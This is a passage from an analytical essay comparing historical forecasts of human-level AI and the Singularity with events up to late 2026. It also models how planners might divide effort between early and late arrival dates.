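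One of Cascio's examples was air monitoring. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced it was upgrading its air-quality stations to detect some biological weapons. Analysing the samples required a lot of computing, which limited the number of stations and the range of germs they could detect. He suggested sending the data to millions of home computers, as the Folding@Home project already did with protein calculations. Researchers anywhere could then download the results and start work on a treatment.

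Cascio admitted that such an open society would take time, but he argued that half-measures would help immediately and that both the threats and the defences could come from existing technology. His proposal therefore didn't depend on when AI arrived, but it assumed that defenders would gain more from open information than attackers would. That is often true of software, where a programmer can send a fix to every user within a day, but a vaccine needs testing and manufacturing before anyone can use it.

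### If the Singularity never came

Vinge himself argued for preparing to live without a Singularity, a future he had sketched in 1998. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he again presented the Singularity alongside a scenario in which some kinds of hardware stopped improving. He devoted a talk to the subject in San Francisco on 15 February 2007, as part of the Long Now Foundation's series on long-term thinking.

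Nobody can make detailed long-term plans for a world they cannot imagine, such as one after the Singularity. But Vinge (2007) pointed out in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that the Singularity might not happen, in which case planning more than fifty years ahead "could have great practical importance". Even a small chance of that future might justify such planning when the survival of civilisation is at stake.

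Vinge had not changed his forecast. In his notes, he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk omits "non-catastrophic". The omission matters because Vinge's wording leaves open the possibility that a catastrophe was more likely than either a Singularity or a long human future without one.

He imagined that programmers would never work out how to write the software. Large projects would fail more and more spectacularly, and companies would stop buying faster computers because nobody could make good use of them. Manufacturers would then slow down, so Moore's law would fail even though physics still allowed better chips. Technologies that depended on AI would not appear either. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity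 was.

Vinge described three scenarios for what might follow. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into a nuclear stand-off based on mutually assured destruction (MAD), which ends in one "bad afternoon". In "The Golden Age", the population peacefully declines, education spreads and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found this last scenario much more plausible than the Golden Age.

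Bostrom (2009) discussed both the failed software and the repeated collapses in *The Future of Humanity*, an essay he circulated in 2007. He doubted that difficulty alone could stop technological progress for good, because people can eventually get through any sequence of manageable steps. He allowed one exception. Progress might stop if every route required an enormously complex system that could not tolerate errors, and nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams would last only if something like this were true.

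Bostrom also thought an endless cycle of collapse was unlikely, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. Sooner or later, people would probably die out, build a civilisation that lasted, or become something more than human. He therefore thought the Wheel of Time could delay the Singularity for thousands of years but did not rule it out. Vinge accepted much of this, since he thought the species would eventually become "something greater" even without a Singularity.

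#### What Vinge wanted people to do

Vinge recommended research into longer, healthier lives, as Reason had, but mainly for humanity's long-term safety. People who might still be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to care about the world at that time. Eventually, some of them would also remember the distant past.

His other main recommendation was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. They would protect humanity against a disaster on one planet and let people learn from more than one civilisation. He compared this kind of learning with the Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to find the causes of heart disease. One person cannot learn the risks of a diet from their own life, and one civilisation has the same trouble judging the risks of nuclear deterrence or environmental change.

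Settlements would first need cheaper rockets. Reaching low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, and Vinge wanted people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight unless it first aimed to cut that cost at least tenfold. He suggested prizes, or promises by governments and large companies to buy a set amount of transport at a set price. He conceded that anyone with cheap access to space would be close to having a weapon of mass destruction. The hedge would therefore create a danger for some years, which he hoped would be small compared with the long-term gain in safety.

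Vinge argued from uncertainty and from how much people stood to lose. He still expected a Singularity if civilisation avoided catastrophe, and he did not claim that AI would be late. His talk therefore answers Yudkowsky's neglect of 2050 better than a confident forecast of 2050 would have, because someone who expected the Singularity soon could accept his argument.

### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

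Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that people could prepare for the future without accurate prediction. They recommended learning from experience, watching the present closely and building healthy institutions that could adapt. Bostrom replied in his essay that each of these depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and choosing an institution that will adapt well requires predicting what it will have to adapt to.

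He agreed that it may often be good to make flexible plans and choose policies that are "robust under a wide range of contingencies", meaning they work fairly well in many possible futures. But he called this "only one part of the solution". He thought people should also try to improve their forecasts, because they might be heading towards dangers that only foresight could help them avoid.

A robust plan differs slightly from a hedge in that it does some good in almost any future. Exercise is robust in this sense, while Lorrey's cryonics would help a young person mainly if something went wrong. The table compares the preparations people suggested, assuming that an early AI turns out well.

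| Preparation | If AI came within twenty years | If AI came much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise (More) | Better health in the meantime | A better chance of living to see it, or a longer ordinary life |
| Cryonics for the young (Lorrey) | Useful only after an early death | A possible second chance, if doctors ever learn to revive people |
| Research on ageing (Reason, Vinge) | Might save people who are already old | Might save people who are now young |
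| Cutting emissions (Schroeder) | Prevents damage that AI might have repaired anyway | Prevents damage that nobody may be able to repair |
| Cheap spaceflight (Vinge) | Hard to judge | People elsewhere could survive a disaster on Earth |

Most of these preparations would do some good whether human-level AI arrives early or late, so choosing among them requires only a rough idea of how likely each case is, not an exact date. The likelihoods matter because money spent on rockets can't also fund research on ageing or AI.

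Bostrom also asked people who dismissed technologies such as AI whether they doubted that anyone could ever build them, or only that anyone would build them soon. Someone who thought a technology could not be built within fifty years should ask whether it could be built within 200 or 10,000. If the doubt is only about timing, people still need to prepare for AI, though they have longer to do it.

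## When spreading effort beats a single bet

Knowing roughly how likely human-level AI is to arrive early doesn't settle how to divide one's effort. Someone who gives early arrival a 90 per cent chance might spend either 90 per cent or all of their effort preparing for it. A small decision model helps to show when each choice is right. The model is a later reconstruction, but it separates several issues that people argued about together in 2001.

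### A model with two cases

Suppose AI comes early with probability *p* and late with probability 1 − *p*. A planner puts a share *x* of their effort into work that pays off only if AI is early, and the rest into work that pays off only if AI is late. Assume for now that the same amount of work does the same amount of good in either case. If *f*(*x*) is the good that a share *x* achieves, the planner wants to maximize *p* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *x*).

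With constant returns, each unit of effort achieves as much as the one before. A unit of early-date work is then worth *p* on average and a unit of late-date work is worth 1 − *p*, so all the effort should go to the more likely case, even if the odds are only 51 to 49.

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*. The best plan gives the last unit of effort the same expected value in both cases, so *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *p*.

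Square-root returns, where doing twice as much good takes four times the effort, lie between these. The same reasoning gives *x*/(1 − *x*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

At *p* = 0.9, roughly the probability that Yudkowsky gave to 2005–2020, the best shares for early-date work are 100, 90 and 98.8 per cent. The last figure, for square-root returns, leaves 1.2 per cent of effort for the late case. Because the first units of effort achieve the most, that small share does 11 per cent of the good that full effort could do if AI is late, and diverting it reduces the good done if AI is early by only 0.6 per cent. But the late case is so unlikely that the hedge raises the expected total by well under 1 per cent. With these returns and equal stakes, Yudkowsky's neglect of the late case was a small mistake, provided his probability was right.

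### Doubting one's own forecast

A forecaster's figure depends on an argument that might be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explained how to allow for this. A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument is sound. The overall probability is that figure times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the probability of the event if the argument is unsound times the chance that it is unsound.

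Suppose a forecaster in 2001 has an argument that gives an early arrival a 90 per cent chance, but is only 60 per cent confident in the argument. Without it, they would put the chance at 20 per cent. Their overall probability should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they are not unfair to a forecaster like Yudkowsky, who relied on an argument that nobody had checked. The 20 per cent figure lies between the typical AGI-09 forecast for 2020 (10 per cent) and the result of Laplace's rule (29 per cent).

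| Returns to effort | Early-date share at *p* = 0.9 | Early-date share at *p* = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% |
| Square root | 98.8% | about 73% |
| Logarithmic | 90% | 62% |

Hedging is worth much more with square-root returns. If the planner puts 73 per cent of the effort into preparing for early AI and 27 per cent into preparing for late AI, the split does 85 per cent of the good that full effort could do if AI is early, and 52 per cent if AI is late. On average, this is about 17 per cent better than betting everything on an early date.

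With constant returns, doubt about the argument doesn't change the best plan until the forecaster's trust in it falls below about 43 per cent. Below that level, *p* is less than one half and all the effort should switch to the late case.

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in catastrophes that experts consider almost impossible, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Doubt about an argument raises such tiny estimates, and they noted that it lowers very high ones in the same way. Confident sceptics of early AI should therefore raise their estimates too. A sceptic whose argument gives early AI a 2 per cent chance, with the same trust in the argument and the same fallback of 20 per cent, should say about 9 per cent.

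### When one case matters more

Equal stakes were a simplification. If a unit of late-date work would do *s* times as much good as a unit of early-date work, the planner should replace 1 − *p* with *s*(1 − *p*) in each formula. At *p* = 0.62 and *s* = 2, the early-date share falls to 45 per cent with logarithmic returns, 40 per cent with square-root returns and zero with constant returns.

The value of work depends on how much difference it makes, as in Yudkowsky's own rule for choosing between actions. If no work done beforehand could change the result of an early hard takeoff, the early case would deserve no effort, however bad the result.

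### Why returns might diminish

How much to hedge depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns from research. Suppose nobody knows how much work a problem will take, even to the nearest factor of ten. It might take 10 researcher-years or 10,000, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 10. The returns are logarithmic because the planner does not know how hard the problem is, which was also true of AI in 2001.

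The argument for spreading effort fails if part of the work has a known minimum and would get less than that. If a project needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine work before anything else can succeed, the first 500 achieve nothing alone. Likewise, a donor with exactly the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted for his software project would do better to fully fund either that project or another with the same minimum than to give each $150,000.

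### The case for the neglected early date

The argument so far assumes that the planner works alone. When other people are also working, diminishing returns can become a reason not to prepare for a late date. If AI had come in 2010, only people working before 2010 could have prepared for it. If it came in 2050, people would have forty more years to prepare, probably with more money and a better idea of what to do. An extra year spent preparing for the early date therefore does more good, because it adds to a smaller total.

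Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on this for research on making AI safe. "Soon" meant within twenty years and "later" meant in the five decades after that. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work for AI soon, relative to a unit for AI later, is the product of three ratios:

- how likely AI soon is, compared with AI later;
- how well people today can aim their work at AI soon, compared with AI later;
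- how much work the later problem will receive in total, compared with the sooner one.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, AI soon was less than a quarter as likely as AI later, but an extra unit of work on AI soon was about three times as valuable.

The result is fragile. Estimates of the last ratio alone ran from 1.4 to 30, which would put the answer anywhere from about 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was doing much of the work. Keeping the median estimates and changing only the returns shows how much:

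| Returns to effort | Effect of a tenfold difference in total work | Value of work for AI soon, relative to AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | × 10 | 3.3 |
| Square root | × 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Constant | none | 0.33 |

Steeply diminishing returns favour hedging most, but they also give the most weight to how neglected each case is. The doubtful forecaster of 2001 thought an early arrival 1.6 times as likely as a late one. If other people were going to do ten times as much work on the late case as on the early one, logarithmic returns would make an extra unit of early-date work about sixteen times as valuable as one of late-date work, and a hedge of 38 per cent would be far too large.

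### Work that cannot wait

This argument assumes that people can do the work for a late arrival later. They can do some of it then, and it is often better to leave it to them. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) points out that people see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends ten years on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have dealt with it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

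Other work loses much of its value if people postpone it. Training is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Changing direction saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Movements and investments grow, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order. Each storey of a skyscraper rests on the one below, so adding builders in the final year does not help much.

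For this kind of work, the large number of future helpers matters much less. If a political movement takes twenty-five years to mature and human-level AI arrives in 2050, anyone who starts in 2040 is too late, however rich or well informed they are. Only people who start by 2025 can finish in time, so the work may be almost as neglected as preparation for an early arrival.

In a separate calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. Adding 1 per cent to the total today then still adds 1 per cent decades later, so the value of new work depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the problem of AI arriving later. Multiplying by the same 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work for AI soon about two-thirds as valuable as work for AI later. Cotton-Barratt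 expected the truth to be somewhere between the two calculations. Neither kind of work was likely to be hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind could easily beat an ordinary one of the other.

The reply is limited because no movement grows exponentially for ever, and assuming that one does favours the later problem. Ord was least sure about work that must be done in stages, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years. There is still reason to prepare for a late date with slow or growing work and to leave most of the specific work for later. Among the preparations people suggested in the 2000s, emissions cuts and research on ageing had to start early, because carbon dioxide accumulates and medical trials take years. People could leave the design of Vinge's space settlements until rockets were cheaper.

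### Whose effort to spread

Few people can usefully divide their working lives between preparing for an early arrival and a late one, and the model does not require them to. If returns are logarithmic and everyone's work adds up, the share of total effort spent on the early case should equal *p*. With ten people and *p* = 0.62, about six should work on the early case. If seven of the other nine already do, the tenth should work entirely on the late one.

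Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, recommends that people specialise in different arrival dates even when they agree about the probabilities. Staff at leading AI companies and people in important government posts are well placed to act quickly, so they should concentrate on early dates, while someone still at school should concentrate on later ones.

This makes Yudkowsky's position look more reasonable than the simple model did. In 2001 the Singularity Institute was tiny, and almost everyone else was saving, studying and voting as if no Singularity was coming. A few people working only on an early date could have been a sensible part of the world's efforts even if *p* was well below one half. But that justifies his choice of work much better than his advice to ignore 2050, which he gave to a whole mailing list. The rest of the world also wasn't doing the slow work of preparing for AI,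 since ordinary pensions and politics took no account of it.

Ord found a similar imbalance twenty-five years later in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026). He argues that governments and academics do too little to prepare for AI coming soon, while people who already work on its dangers may be neglecting the chance that it comes late. His median estimate is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 per cent range is three to a hundred years away.

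Ord tests a slow project by asking how much of its value it would lose to the risk of finishing too late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives such AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. That loss is modest because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Neglectedness also counts against slow projects, and Ord thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time.

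In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said the aim is to hedge against an early arrival without overcommitting to it. He agreed that preparing for an early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected blanket advice to take only projects that pay off within a year or two.

### Different stakes for different work

The advantages of work aimed at an early arrival also depend on its goal. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and ask in which world effort would do the most good.

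Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding other disasters, such as a handful of people seizing control of most of the world's resources. Both put the value of the future highest in the 2035 world, 29 per cent above the 2027 world on Taylor's figures and 54 per cent above it on MacAskill's. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

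Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can manage that, because few other people will be ready to help if AI arrives early. Donors probably can't, because new projects would have little time to grow and spend the money well. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

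The figures are rough, and MacAskill and Taylor say that estimating them on a different day could have changed which world came out best. The point that neglectedness is only one part of the stakes depends less on them. Two people with the same probabilities can have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

### Plans that are useful at any date

Work that would help whether human-level AI arrives early or late partly avoids the need to choose between the two cases, and several recent safety plans aim to include such work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of arrival dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, for AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It therefore calls for an "anytime" approach, a set of safety measures that developers could put in place if such AI came soon.

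*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends running projects with different completion dates in parallel, so that the best available protection is ready whenever people need it. Its short-term project is a guardrail, a program that estimates how likely carrying out a user's request is to cause serious harm. Its long-term project is a different kind of AI with much stronger safety guarantees. This plan hedges against uncertainty about timing, and researchers could also use the guardrail while they waited for the slower project.

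In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues object to the common argument that early dates should come first because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They say the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, and that the harm from preparing too much is easy to miss. For example, badly designed rules might shut out small companies, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

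Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with investments that are worthwhile whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can test AI systems. They also suggest that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. For example, planners should rethink plans that assume a late date if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

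### How wrong can the date be?

A planner can also ask how large an error in the date would change the plan. Ben Goertzel did this for OpenCogPrime, his design for a human-level AI. In an online discussion, he said he thought it reasonably likely that the design could succeed in about three to ten years, given enough funding. If he learned that his estimate was wrong by a factor of five, he would still consider the work roughly as worthwhile. If it was wrong by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider switching to brain scanning, quantum computing or a completely different design.

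Multiplying three to ten years by five gives fifteen to fifty years, and multiplying by ten gives thirty to a hundred. Goertzel's test shows that his choice of work did not depend much on his forecast, so he could be very unsure of the date and still know what to do next. It does not show that the design would work or that building it quickly was wise.

Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting political work depended much more on the forecast than Goertzel's plan did. In 2001, Yudkowsky's earliest likely date was 2008, seven years away. A movement that needed twenty-five years would have been in time if the wait turned out to be 3.6 times as long, a delay that would not have changed Goertzel's plan. Yudkowsky's latest date, 2020, was nineteen years away, so a wait about a third longer than that would have been enough.

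## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

Scoring these forecasts requires deciding whether human-level AI has arrived, and people still disagreed about that in December 2026. The best programs could prove famous theorems and finish more than a day's programming without help. They did much worse at work whose results nobody could quickly check.

### What AI could do by December 2026

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models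 reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent throughout. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or about 62.

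Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date can't be predicted because it needs insight. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

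Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. So machines could do a good deal of original mathematics alone, but the most famous result still came from a machine and an expert working together.

AI did less well on open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are not. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue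 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can define a correct answer or confirming one takes years.

The gap also appears within a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test but 41.4 per cent on a test that resembles ordinary office procedures. Reliability was another weakness. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the model could work alone for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too freely and lost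 $62,000 in four months.

Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons implied by benchmark trends with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

### Whether this is human-level AI

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

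Even on a single test, a model's score can depend heavily on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions and measures whether it can work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score reflects how people would normally use the model, with a working memory, while the lower one allows a fairer comparison with other companies' models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

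People also mean different things by the term. Huxiu lists four definitions, based on the economic value of the work a machine can do, how efficiently it learns, how it performs across a range of mental abilities, and how much it speeds up research. A model can meet one definition but not another. The participants at AGI-09 had already run into this problem when they could not agree on the order of their milestones.

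Two readings of "human-level AI" cover most of the disagreement. On the loose reading, it means one general program that matches a skilled person at most kinds of intellectual task, when someone sets the task clearly and can check the answer. Such a program existed by September 2026, and perhaps a year or two earlier. On the strict reading, the program must do roughly the full range of a person's intellectual work, including choosing a research question or running a shop, about as reliably as a person does. No program met that standard in December 2026.

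Neither reading means that the Singularity has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the nearest thing to an early sign. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

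Because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their own forecast forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. If they are right, the strict reading could soon apply to at least one profession. But this is another forecast of a near date, and it is still untested.

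### The dates, one by one

In the table, "open" means that the deadline has not passed and the event has not happened.

| Forecast | Event | Strict reading | Loose reading | Direction of error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, by 2006 | Singularity | Missed | Missed | At least 20 years too early |
| Pearson, 2010 | Machine billions of times as intelligent as a person | Missed | Missed | At least 16 years too early |
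| Pearson, 2015 | Computers equal people in overall intelligence | Missed | Missed | About ten years too early, or more |
| Yudkowsky, 2005–2020 | Singularity | Missed | Missed | At least 6 years too early |
| Eder, 2015–2030 | Singularity | Open | Open | None yet |
| Vinge, 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open | Arguably borne out | None yet |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | Human-level AI | Open | Borne out | Up to a few years too late, if the loose reading is right |
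| Bostrom, by 2033 (under 50%) | Superintelligence | Open | Open | None yet |
| AI@50, "More than 50 years" | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Open until 2056 | Missed | About 30 years too late, if the loose reading is right |
| AI@50, "Never" | Same | Open | Missed | Too late, if the loose reading is right |

Yudkowsky's miss is the most instructive because he started with a better date, 2025, which he abandoned in January 2001. On the loose reading, human-level AI arrived within a year or two of that date. His new argument about the speed of neurons made his forecast worse, and even a calculation he made as a teenager, which pointed to 2021, was closer. The AI developer Peter Voss later made the same kind of mistake in a 2007 talk listed by AI Impacts, where he predicted human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five.

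Vinge's forecast is harder to judge because he also counted people whom computers had made superhuman. Alpöge and Claude together proved a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, which could count as an example. But Vinge also expected existing models of the world to stop working afterwards. Mortgages, elections and school timetables carried on much as before, so it is safer to treat his forecast as still open.

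Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 has held up well for a date first published in the 1990s. His bet with Kapor is still undecided, and neither reading settles his forecast by his own criterion, a demanding Turing test. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2028 as his expected date in 2009 and stood by it in 2012, according to AI Impacts. Of the mailing-list forecasts, Leitl's, which peaked slightly after 2020, now looks best.

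Because Bostrom put the chance below 50 per cent, the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 would count against his forecast without showing that it was wrong. Events can prove the AI@50 respondents who answered "Never" wrong, but can never prove them right. Any of them who were thinking of consciousness could keep their answer whatever machines learned to do.

On the strict reading, human-level AI has not yet arrived, so the only forecasts that can have failed so far are those that predicted it too early. Counting misses therefore makes people who predicted late dates look accurate, even if they guessed.

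Recent forecasters have sometimes erred in the other direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. Within two months a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, which may have been better than Cotra thought in March. But that figure came from a different set of tasks, so it does not settle the question.

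### Scoring a probability

Calling a forecast "missed" treats someone who was nearly certain of an early date the same as someone who was only leaning towards one. A common way to distinguish them is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and someone who was certain and right scores zero. Forecasters minimise their expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

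The Singularity did not arrive by the end of 2020. Yudkowsky's figures of October 2001 left about 5 per cent for that outcome, so his penalty is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Someone who had left 50 per cent would have a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.7. The difference is ln 10, or 2.3, because the second person thought the outcome ten times as likely.

The loose reading gives human-level AI an approximate arrival date, so the forecasts can also be tested on timing. If it arrived between 2021 and 2026, and both people had spread their remaining probability evenly over the fifty years from 2021 to 2070, those six years would get 12 per cent of each person's remainder. The cautious forecaster would have given them 6 per cent and scored 2.8, while the confident one would have given them 0.6 per cent and scored 5.1. The gap is still 2.3, but the cautious forecaster no longer looks especially good, because they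 left room for a late arrival without predicting when it would happen.

Under a logarithmic scoring rule (using natural logs), a forecaster who said "Never" and meant a probability of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if human-level AI arrived. The penalty would be 4.6 if the forecaster had instead given it a 1 per cent chance.

One outcome can't show who reasoned better. If a person makes many forecasts at 95 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time, one forecast in twenty will still receive the penalty of 3.0. Their average penalty will be about 0.2, far lower than the 0.7 of someone who always says 50 per cent. A bad argument can also lead to a good score. Anyone who expected AI in 2100 because they thought computers would stop improving in 2005 would have scored almost perfectly on the question about 2020.

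Counting several forecasters together adds less evidence than it seems to, because many of them shared the same assumptions, which makes their failures closer to one failure than to several.

The better evidence against Yudkowsky's reasoning was already available in 2001. He allowed only about a 5% chance for all the ways his unchecked argument and unwritten design could fail, which would have been overconfident even if the Singularity had arrived in 2010.

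### What the forecasters said later

Yudkowsky disowned his early writings as a whole. In autobiographical essays in 2008, he explained more specifically what had gone wrong, though he wrote mainly about values, not dates. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the right goals for itself, which made building one quickly look safer than it was.

Yudkowsky continued to expect AI fairly soon. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before 2030. Because Caplan, the sceptic, paid first, the bet avoided the problem that made Newstrom's offer so unattractive to believers. Yudkowsky warned people not to read the bet as a firm forecast.

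Bostrom had less to retract, and after his 2008 postscript he moved further away from a single date. AI Impacts summarises the conclusion of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a fairly sizeable chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century, with some chance that it would come much sooner or much later. This is vaguer than "the first third of the century" but more useful for planning because it allows for both early and late arrival.

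Kurzweil defended his record and kept his dates. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Stuart Armstrong recruited to assess his predictions for 2009 rated fewer than half of them true. Many of the predictions were loosely worded, so both sides could judge them generously or strictly. Vinge also stood by his range. He said again in 2008 that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, and he died in March 2024, before the range ended.

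### What the plans achieved

Whether a plan does any good doesn't depend only on whether its author got the date right. Yudkowsky's plan failed completely as a way of producing AI by 2010. The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI, and Flare never became the widely used programming language that the plan required.

The institute had much more influence through the people it reached. Legg and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel through its 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of the first investors in their company, DeepMind. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, since Yudkowsky by then saw such companies as a danger to everyone. If Altman was even partly right, the institute helped speed up AI after its founder had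 stopped wanting that.

The institute's safety research is harder to credit with results. In 2020 MIRI, as the institute was by then called, told its supporters that the main research programme it had started three years earlier had largely failed. The safety method that developers adopted most widely came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, who in 2017 trained programs on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots helpful and less offensive. It owed more to ordinary machine learning than to the theory of seed AI. The early writers succeeded more clearly in persuading people that the problem was real. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

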